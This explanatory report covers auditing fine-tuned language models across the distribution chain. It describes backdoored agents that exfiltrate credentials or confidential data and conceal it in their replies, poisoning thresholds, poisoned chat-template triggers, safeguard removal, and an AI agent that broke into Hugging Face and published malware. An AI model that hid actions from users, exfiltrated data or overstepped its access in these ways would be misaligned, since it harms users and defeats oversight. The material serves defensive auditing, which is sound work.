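# Auditing Fine-Tuned AI Models Before They Reach Users Through Third-Party Interfaces

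## How a fine-tuned model reaches its users

A fine-tuned language model is a general model (the base model) trained further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might want one that drafts discharge letters, and a game studio might want one that stays in character. Auditing such a model means checking, before people rely on it, that it behaves as its publisher claims and that nobody has secretly added other behavior. Most people who use a fine-tuned model did not train it, and often neither did whoever supplied it to them. They download a copy that a stranger has repackaged, or they use a third-party interface. This is an app, site or API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another) whose operator did not train the model.

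Much of this traffic starts at Hugging Face, the largest hub, where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), written by the developer of a malware scanner, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. A repository is one publisher's folder for one model. Many hold GGUF files, the single-file format that people mostly use to run models on their own machines. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reported over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. These model and file counts show how much is available but not how many people use it.

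Hermes 4, a family of models from Nous Research, is a convenient example because it reaches users by nearly every route. Nous Research fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 14-billion-parameter version from Alibaba's Qwen 3.

### From base model to fine-tuned model

A model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The base model's developer provides these as files. Fine-tuning software then shows the model an example, measures how much its output differs from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. *Hermes 4 14B*, Nous Research's page for the model on the hub, lists about 5 million examples and 60 billion tokens (word fragments) for Hermes 4's fine-tuning, compared with 1 million examples for the previous generation.

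The fine-tuner can publish the complete new weights or only an adapter, a small file of weight changes that loads on top of the base model. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B and A. The software then runs the model with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% of that. An adapter therefore takes few resources to make and is easy to share, but it can't run without a base model, so an auditor has to test it together with the one it will run on.

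The weights come with a chat template. A language model reads one continuous stream of text and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The template is a small program that converts the conversation into that stream, marking which parts come from the user, the model and the operator. It can also add instructions. With Hermes 4, a developer who supplies a list of tools can have the template write the matching system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes a conversation. This is useful, but it also means that a program bundled with the model can give the model instructions that no user typed.

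Nous Research also recommends settings, such as a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). Anyone who downloads the release can read the template and settings and load the weights. If they also have the base model, they can subtract one set of weights from the other. From the billions of small differences, they can tell that training happened and roughly where, but they can't read what the model learned. The training examples would help, but they are usually missing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% had disclosed training datasets.

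### The person who compresses it

Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. The *Hermes 4 70B* download page in LM Studio, a popular desktop app for running models, lists a minimum of only 40 gigabytes because the weights have been compressed, or quantized. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the common GGUF methods, which divide the weights into blocks and store each weight as a short code, often four bits, with a scale for the block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. Some repackagers first run the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most, then store those weights more precisely.

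The output is one GGUF file containing a header, a table of settings, an index of the weights, and the weights themselves, in that order. The table of settings includes the chat template, which is a program that runs on every request. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) describes GGUF as a tensor-only format, meaning one that holds only tables of numbers. That is a fair contrast with older formats that could run arbitrary code on loading, but it leaves out the template.

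The fine-tuner often has no part in this step. Nous Research publishes its own server version at half the usual precision, but for GGUF it links to files from the LM Studio team. LM Studio may in turn rely on someone else. The page for LM Studio's *Qwen3 4B GGUF*, an unrelated model, credits Qwen as the creator and an account called bartowski as the source of the compressed file. In September 2025, bartowski's profile described a research engineer at another AI company who was also LM Studio's official model curator. So a person who runs a Qwen model in LM Studio may be using a file produced by an individual outside both organisations.

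Fogel and colleagues report that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the community to make the GGUF files that people actually run. The reason is probably workload more than policy. Liu and Tsai found a single publisher offering one small model in 23 compression types, each balancing size and quality differently, and there are rival formats for other software and for Apple machines. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified at least 1,055 accounts on the hub that make models with their refusals deliberately removed, and at least 1,011 that repackage them. Repackaging has become a specialty, and only 24% of the makers also do it. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and the busiest takes requests from the public.

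One exception is *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), an engineering study that gives the origin of all 15 GGUF files used in its experiments. Three came from IBM, which packages its own Granite models. The other twelve, versions of Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, came from Unsloth, a third party. None of the 15 was a low-precision file, so Unsloth's repackaging was more or less a change of format.

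A repackager can alter anything in the file, and the next party has a hard time telling an alteration from ordinary variation. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on 22 August 2026 and found that 61 of the 100 most popular models were available from at least two independent publishers. It also grouped files from different publishers that held the same model at the same compression setting. In 724 of 738 groups (98.1%), no two publishers had an identical file. Most of these differences are innocent. Where publishers had calibrated differently, the median pair of files still agreed on 81% of the bytes that could be aligned. But a checksum, the short fingerprint that people use to compare files, is different whether one byte has changed or all of them, so a mismatch between two publishers' copies is normal and is almost no evidence of tampering.

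A downloader also can't easily redo the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories, from 61 publishers, and none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce its file. Even without tampering, two runs on different machines can round differently and store different weights. When they worked out the missing details, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight test files exactly, so the main obstacle is poor record-keeping. Until that improves, a developer's cryptographic signature on the original weights gives no assurance about the compressed file.

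A repackager can also change the chat template. In *Hermes 4 70B u*, an account named genevaquant offers a copy of the model with what it advertises as "chat template fixes". This account disclosed the change, but the format doesn't require repackagers to do so.

### Hub, host, router and app

The hub stores the files and displays the publisher's description and a download count. Fogel and colleagues point out that people treat the download count as an informal sign of safety. The hub can inspect the full contents of a public file, but not the process the publisher used to make it.

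Many users never download a model. Instead, a host runs it on its own machines and sells access to its answers. The host chooses which copy of the weights to load, at what precision, with which template and settings, and how much text the model can take in at once. Featherless' product page *Hermes 4 70B* offers the model at reduced precision with a limit of 32,768 tokens, while OpenRouter's Nous Hermes 4 70B listing gives a limit of 131,000. Both companies disclose their limits, and a shorter one isn't improper, but a customer who submits a long contract to "Hermes 4 70B" gets a different product from each. Nous Research also hosts models through its own portal, and names three other companies that serve the 14-billion-parameter version.

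OpenRouter is a router, a service that passes requests from an app to one of several hosts and passes the answers back. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the host. The router therefore holds the whole exchange as plain text, including prompts, answers and any instructions for tools, and can read or rewrite all of it. The customer cannot tell from outside whether an answer is the host's own or a substitute. This describes what the design allows and does not imply that any company abuses it.

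At the last stage, the app's operator picks the model and writes the system prompt, which alone can change the model's behaviour considerably. On Nous Research's own portal, a particular system prompt switches on the reasoning mode of some Hermes models. Users seldom see the prompt, and many would not know which model is answering, let alone which model file is being used.

### Downloading a model and renting one

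An auditor's access depends on whether they download the model or use it through a host. An auditor who downloads it can read its template, compare its weights with the fine-tuner's release and watch its internal activity as it runs, which makes a white-box audit possible. They can also keep the file, so the model they run later is the same one they tested.

Someone who can reach a model only through an API is limited to a black-box audit, which means sending inputs and studying outputs. The result holds only for whatever the host was running at the time. Some models are available only through an API. A few developers, for example, let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, so even the fine-tuner never holds the weights. Hermes 4 is available both through an API and as downloadable weights. An auditor can thoroughly check and clear the weights without learning anything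 definite about the copy behind a particular app.

### Tampering, accident and declared change

If an audited model gives detailed help with something its base model refused, an auditor can't tell from the test result alone which of three quite different explanations is correct.

Tampering is a change to a model, its files or its answers that someone has hidden from the people who rely on it. Auditors worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, date or situation. Without it the model can look normal, so passing a test is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

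The change may also be accidental. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a fine-tuner who trains on harmless customer-service transcripts can weaken them without intending to or noticing. A careless repackager could also weaken them by running the model with a different template from the one it learned with. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work, ChatBug, which showed that such a mismatch can lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

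Some publishers weaken a model's safety behaviour deliberately and say so. Nous Research advertises reduced refusal rates as a selling point of Hermes 4, and the OpenRouter and LM Studio pages repeat the claim. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safety behaviour deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies. It searched mostly for revealing words in names and descriptions, so the count over-represents models whose publishers label them that way. Some of this is ordinary business. The company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from the creator of the Dolphin family of models, and community repackagers made 73 further copies.

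Users may never learn of a change that a model's publisher declared publicly, because an app built on one of those 73 copies need not mention it. Declaring one change can also help hide something else. The largest malicious campaign in Düzgün's scan used models that were openly uncensored. An auditor therefore has to compare the model's behaviour with what its publisher declared, and then check whether the declaration reached the people using it.

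How much of that comparison a party can make depends on its place in the chain. The table shows what each party can usually do, though a contract or an unusually open publisher can make more possible.

| Party | What it hands on | What it can change | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Full-precision weights, chat template | Anything in the original release | Its own weights and training data; later versions only if someone publishes them |
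| Fine-tuner | New weights or an adapter, template, recommended settings | Weights, template, settings | Base weights, unless the model is closed; rarely the base model's training data |
| Repackager | Compressed file, usually GGUF | Everything in the file | The fine-tuner's published weights and template; rarely the training data |
| Hub | Files, description, download count | Which files it lists and serves | Every byte of a public file, but not how the publisher made it |
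| Host | Answers | Copy of the model, precision, template, settings, length limit | The files it loads and the requests it receives |
| Router | Requests in one direction, answers in the other | Choice of host; the text in both directions | All the text that passes through; not the host's weights or settings |
| App operator renting a model | Answers inside its own product | Choice of model, system prompt, what the user sees | Its own prompt and the answers that come back |
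| User who downloads | Nothing further | Anything on their own machine | Weights, template and settings; rarely the training data |
| User of an app or API | Nothing further | Their own messages and any settings on offer | The answers, and whatever the operator chooses to disclose |

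## What a tampered model can do, and to how many people

A change to a model's weights stays with the model wherever it runs, including on a host that runs the file unaltered or a laptop with no internet connection. An auditor can open a model's files and find malware or a poisoned chat template, but nobody can read the weights that way. The auditor therefore has to know in advance which harms to look for, most of which look like good service to the user.

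### What the user would notice

The most familiar harm is the loss of refusals. Only users who ask for something dangerous will notice it, because the model answers them. Most of the harm falls on people who aren't using the model. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is about terrorist misuse of AI, including open-weight models whose refusals someone has removed. App operators are also affected. A homework app for teenagers may depend on refusals that its operator never wrote, and the operator could first learn they are gone from a parent's complaint. If the change is a backdoor, testing the model with a few forbidden questions gives false reassurance.

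Insecure code is easier to catch in principle, because the flaw is visible. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes training open-weight models to insert malicious code only when asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models did so in 100% of those requests and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. A programmer using such a model would see a plausible fix and have to read it closely to find the extra lines.

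Agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a command line, may cause harm that doesn't appear on the screen. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model with only half a billion parameters as an assistant for drug researchers. When a conversation contained confidential compound data, the model called its email tool to send the data to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine. The user sees only the answer, but a log of the agent's actions would show the email if somebody checked it.

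Slanted advice doesn't even leave that trace. If a model steers people towards one brand of painkiller, each answer could pass for an honest opinion, and the slant shows only when someone compares many answers to matched questions. The best-documented example is censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. R1dacted, a study Kaplan cites, found that R1 still censors its answers when people run it offline on their own hardware. China's rules on generative AI are public, so this is closer to declared policy than to tampering, but a customer of a foreign app built on R1 may not know the policy applies to them.

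A model can also covertly favour one company or politician. It might praise a company's products whenever a user compares suppliers, or leave out a candidate's scandals. Users would be no more likely to notice this than any other slant. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post that accompanies a benchmark of deliberately backdoored models, lists favouring a particular entity among the behaviours an attacker might plant.

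The base model's own developer could also benefit from tampering. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoor that a developer plants in a base model before release. After another company fine-tunes the model on private data, the developer can recover much of that data just by prompting the finished model. In tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers extracted as much as 76.3% of the fine-tuning data in what they considered practical settings. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its discharge letters would see it draft good letters and, in normal use, would have no sign that the developer could extract the originals.

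### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

An attacker who doesn't control a model's training can try to slip examples into its training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

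The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish would annoy users more than it would harm them. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly on a newly trained model, whereas they could reliably measure a backdoor that writes vulnerable code only after further fine-tuning. So the study doesn't establish that 250 documents would plant a backdoor more useful to an attacker in a finished product. The team also tested a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened it.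 The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the size of Hermes 4 70B.

The same paper's fine-tuning tests are closer to what an auditor of a fine-tuned model faces. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

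Katie Paxton-Fear gave a far lower number in July 2026. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, a code-security company. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French news report, quotes her social-media post about the test. She first found that fine-tuning could easily change how a model formats names in JavaScript, even when she told the model to keep the old format. Then she planted what she calls a real backdoor. Ten training examples were enough to make the model's code consistently vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and she found larger models easier to poison. The report doesn't name the model or say how many prompts she tried, so her test is better evidence that poisoning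 is easy than that ten examples is the threshold.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed many more examples to train a more complicated backdoor. They fine-tuned two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as software agents that issue commands. The agents were trained to upload the user's credentials while carrying out the user's request once the system date reached a chosen year. They did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting none of their replies mentioned the upload. An unmodified model mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers inserted the same upload into its conversation. The agents learned to leave the upload out of their replies from training examples that did the same, without any separate training in concealment.

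Across 161 training runs, the SilentCall backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, adding clean data didn't weaken the backdoor. But when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the agents also uploaded credentials on ordinary requests, where an auditor could catch them without knowing the trigger. Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter versions averaged within 0.6 points of the base model over 18 benchmarks. The smaller versions lost about 6 points, which a buyer would probably attribute to the fine-tuning.

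The counts of ten, 250 and 750 differ partly because the tasks differ. Making a model write worse code in general is probably easier than teaching it to take an action under a certain condition and not mention it. Kaplan managed a crude version of the second task with about 200 examples, half of them clean. An auditor can't treat any of these figures as a threshold below which a model is safe, or assume that a large clean dataset makes it safe.

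An attacker who has the weights may not need training examples. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a November 2026 attack in which Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos altered ten neurons (small units of the network) in an 8-billion-parameter agent without retraining it. The agent worked on a server fault normally for three turns. When a routine error message then came back, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Checking the training data would not reveal this attack, since it doesn't use any.

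### Safeguards lost on purpose and by accident

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and found that it would then comply with nearly any harmful instruction. That model is now obsolete, but open-weight models are still vulnerable. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a 2026 study with the non-profit FAR.AI, in which researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and were able to remove the safeguards from all of them. People can now also suppress refusals without harmful examples by editing the weights directly, a technique called abliteration. Many of the openly uncensored models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face are advertised as abliterated.

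Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less severely. Narrow training can also accidentally change behaviour unrelated to its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces a summary of later experiments, including one in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model began to behave as though it were the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

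In another, they trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, so someone reviewing the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them. Yet the model adopted his persona and misbehaved broadly. This was a deliberate test of poisoning, but a fine-tuner could put together a similar dataset by accident.

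Users of a model damaged in this way might notice odd or hostile remarks in unrelated conversations. These changes generally have no trigger, so ordinary testing can find them if it goes beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. A hospital that tests its letter-drafting model only on letters could miss the problem.

One widely used product may be an exception. According to Lakera, an AI security company, typing one short phrase removed all the safeguards from xAI's Grok 4 when it came out. Lakera thinks the likely cause was that Grok's training data contained many posts from X with prompts for getting around refusals, though it offers no proof. If Lakera is right, a public model acquired a working backdoor by accident.

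### How many people a rare trigger reaches

Suppose a million people each hold ten conversations a week with a model, and the trigger occurs at random in one conversation in 10,000. It would affect 1,000 of the 10 million conversations each week, nearly all with different people. Over a year, about 51,000 users, or 5%, would encounter it at least once.

If an auditor sends the model 1,000 prompts with the same mix of subjects as the users' conversations, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts, which is roughly three divided by the trigger's frequency. The table applies the same calculation to other frequencies.

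| Trigger occurs in | Conversations affected per week | Chance of meeting it in 1,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1% | 300,000 |

These numbers are correct only if the auditor recognises the bad behaviour every time it appears. If they recognise it only half the time, they need 60,000 prompts instead of 30,000. They could recognise slanted advice much less often than that, because no single answer looks wrong.

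Real triggers are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Kaplan's trigger was confidential drug data, so the 1,000 weekly conversations could all come from 100 researchers at one company. A general set of test prompts might contain nothing like them. AISLE's models would affect few users directly, because few people edit the Linux kernel. But the kernel runs on servers and phones worldwide, so an inserted flaw that got through review could affect far more people than used the model.

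Some triggers can't occur during the audit, however many prompts the auditor sends. The SilentCall agents behave properly until the trigger year arrives. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. Before that adaptation, most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. If language models can carry a similar backdoor, someone could check a base model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

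### Has anyone seen it happen?

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and much of it from companies that sell defences. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published the same month as Paxton-Fear's test, acknowledges there is "no public evidence" of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Kaplan looked for public signs that a government had ordered its labs to add backdoors and also found none.

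Two relevant discoveries have followed, both in November 2026, and neither involved altered weights. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, and the main campaign used malware hidden after the weights and poisoned chat templates. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog caught an account publishing a fake Llama model whose files were a credential-stealing program. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The closest thing to a public case of altered weights is still a 2023 demonstration, in which the company Mithril Security edited a false fact into an open model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's.

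One explanation is that tampering with weights is rare because criminals have better options. Ordinary malware works as soon as the victim runs it, while a backdoor in the weights does nothing until people adopt the model, give it access to something valuable and happen to trigger the backdoor. The November cases fit this explanation, since the attackers used the hub and chose the simpler method. But the cases are also consistent with poor detection. Investigators found malware because their tools can recognise it, and a file scan would have missed a model trained to give bad advice.

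The tools for finding altered behaviour are much weaker. Microsoft said in February 2026 that it had built a backdoor scanner, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. Kaplan also cites a theoretical result that some machine-learning models can carry backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the weights, though nobody knows how far this applies to language models. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that Semgrep focuses too much on whether anyone can reverse-engineer weights, when the real gap is in records of where a model came from and evidence of whether someone has changed it. That seems right as a guide to fixing the problem, but those records are mostly missing for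 now, so investigators can't use them to find past cases.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence when someone was likely to notice one. If people would detect and report 80% of models with a certain kind of tampering, hearing of none cuts the odds that such a model exists to a fifth of what they were. If they would report only 5%, the odds fall by just a twentieth. These percentages are invented, but the harms do differ in roughly this way. An agent that regularly sent credentials to a strange address would leave traces on thousands of networks, and with a million users somebody would probably have spotted it, so this is probably uncommon in popular models. The absence of reports is hardly any evidence against slanted advice or a trigger aimed at one company.

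Semgrep's statement also covers only widely used models. Many fine-tuned models and repackaged copies have a few hundred downloads and no independent tester, so tampering with them wouldn't show up as a public case.

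## Checking the files that come with a model

Besides the weights, a model download usually includes a description, settings and a chat template, and sometimes program code. An auditor can read nearly all of this without running the model, and should do so first, because some malicious files act as soon as software loads them. Investigators who reported malicious models on Hugging Face in 2026 found harmful code, poisoned chat templates and hidden programs, all of which an auditor can look for in the files.

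### The publisher and the name

In May 2026 a fake model topped Hugging Face's trending list. It posed as Privacy Filter, which OpenAI had released the month before to find and remove personal details in text. The security company HiddenLayer identified the fake on 7 May and describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

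The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script.

The fake was recognizable by its account name, "Open-OSS". The genuine model is at "openai/privacy-filter" (The Hacker News, 2026). An auditor can catch this kind of fake by following the link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub, and then comparing the account name letter by letter.

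Checking that a model comes from the publisher's genuine account works less well for repackaged models, which usually come from someone with no official standing. HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories under another account, most of them named like ordinary community repackagings of popular models, so there was no genuine account to compare them with. The check also assumes that the hub serves what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face itself, though Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

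The auditor should also check that the folder contains a model. Even after heavy compression, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 or 5 gigabytes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model, found in March, that had a 10.2-kilobyte file in place of real weights. The file gave an attacker remote control of the machine. People downloaded it 108 times in three days.

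### Code that runs when the model loads

That 10.2-kilobyte file was a pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data. Software follows the instructions when it opens the file, so a malicious pickle can start any program. The newer Safetensors format stores only numbers and an index, which removes this danger from the weights file but not from the rest of the folder.

Some models also come with their own Python code, often because the standard software doesn't support their design yet. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, is supposed to run this code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Other hubs have the same problem. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of code that runs when a model is loaded, and it covered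 five model-sharing platforms.

Attackers used the setting in the autumn of 2026. Pluto Security found seven accounts hosting 31 malicious repositories that posed as small Qwen2 test models. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Pluto's findings, says the campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If a user allowed a repository's code to run, it ran before any model loaded.

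The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto warns against counting downloads as infections. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer machines ran the miner, or that they didn't run it for long.

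The fake Llama model that JFrog caught on 24 November could run malicious code in more than one way. According to ThreatRoundup, its configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python files, and two pickle files held the same credential-stealing program. JFrog traced the model to an AI agent, which tested it on its own machine and published its own keys 14 seconds after the upload. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that had no weights and so no pickle to scan. PyTorch (the software underneath most models) blocks these pickles by default from version 2.6 onwards, but it doesn't block Python files that the user has agreed to run.

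The auditor lists every file, looks for Python code and pickle-format weights, and checks the configuration for entries that point to code. If the model doesn't need custom code, the simplest rule is to reject any copy that includes it. If the model does need it, a programmer has to read the code carefully. The fake Privacy Filter's script began with a dummy model and made-up training output, so someone skimming it would have taken it for an ordinary loader.

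Reading the code also cannot reveal commands that a script fetches when it runs. The Privacy Filter script took its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change what it did without changing any file in the repository. An auditor should fail code that downloads and runs other code, even if the download looks harmless during the audit.

Leaving trust_remote_code off isn't complete protection either. *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a flaw, which Pluto disclosed in June, that let a malicious configuration file run code during a routine load even with the setting off. The flaw affects Transformers versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026), so an auditor using one of those should update before loading anything.

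### How a chat template can hold a backdoor

Anyone who edits a chat template can add to the text that the model reads. A poisoned template produces the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger. It then adds the attacker's instruction before everything else, including the app operator's system prompt. Models learn in training to give text in that position the most authority. The weights are still the official ones, and the user sees only their own message and the answer.

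This makes the backdoor very hard to find by testing. Without the trigger, the model behaves exactly as it would with a clean template. An auditor who tests the weights with their own clean template won't find the backdoor even if they happen to type the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using a clean or poisoned template with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. With the poisoned template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 0.2% right, while the Qwen models did best, at about 25%.

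In the other conditions, average accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points, which Fogel and colleagues describe as no measurable loss, though accuracy for OpenAI's gpt-oss varied by 6 points. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, a model asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible and in 81% when it was in a part of the answer that readers don't normally see. They never did so without the trigger. Fogel and colleagues then repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Switching engines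 doesn't prevent the attack, because all four apply the template before the model reads anything.

A poisoned model can do more harm when it runs an agent. Fogel and colleagues ran an unmodified shopping agent on a poisoned copy of a Qwen 3 model. The trigger was wording that normally appears on a checkout page, so the customer didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three runs that didn't reach the checkout.

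Seven runs is a small sample, but the team also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard agent benchmarks. On one, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models and 19% with a third, a small Qwen 3. The Qwen model often focused on the user's task and lost track of the hidden instruction, or ran out of room while reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't seem to reflect caution.

The benchmarks come with defences against prompt injection, which is when an agent picks up malicious instructions from a web page or email. Most made almost no difference, because they guard against text that arrives from outside, and the template adds its text above that text. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

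A template is readable text, so an auditor can inspect it directly. In Fogel and colleagues' files, the added block was under ten lines, while templates can run to hundreds. The researchers suggest looking for code that combines a loop over the messages, a test for a particular string in the user's message, and an instruction added to the system prompt when that string is present. Each has ordinary uses, but the combination is suspicious, especially next to a web address or an instruction to conceal something. An automatic search for this pattern would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, though they acknowledge that an attacker who expects the search can disguise the code.

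Only some of the poisoned templates that Düzgün found in November fit the pattern. The template in three models from an account called timdedid followed it closely. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction that ordered any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The template in two models from an account called Mir2k had no trigger. It told the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to paste into Windows. An auditor should therefore question any instruction that a template adds, whether or not it depends on what the user writes.

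A template can also attack the computer instead of the model. The template in JFrog's fake Llama tried to break out of the template engine and run code on the server. Transformers blocks this by running templates in a restricted engine, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers don't use one. A restricted engine doesn't stop a poisoned instruction, because the instruction uses only features that every template needs.

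### Comparing the template with the official one

An auditor who isn't sure what a normal template looks like can compare the model's template with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and lists the lines that differ from the original. Added logic stands out in this list even if it's partly disguised. The auditor needs to trust the original, and a fine-tuned model may have two, one from the fine-tuner and one from the base model's developer. The repackager's template should match the fine-tuner's, and any differences between the fine-tuner's and the base developer's should have an explanation.

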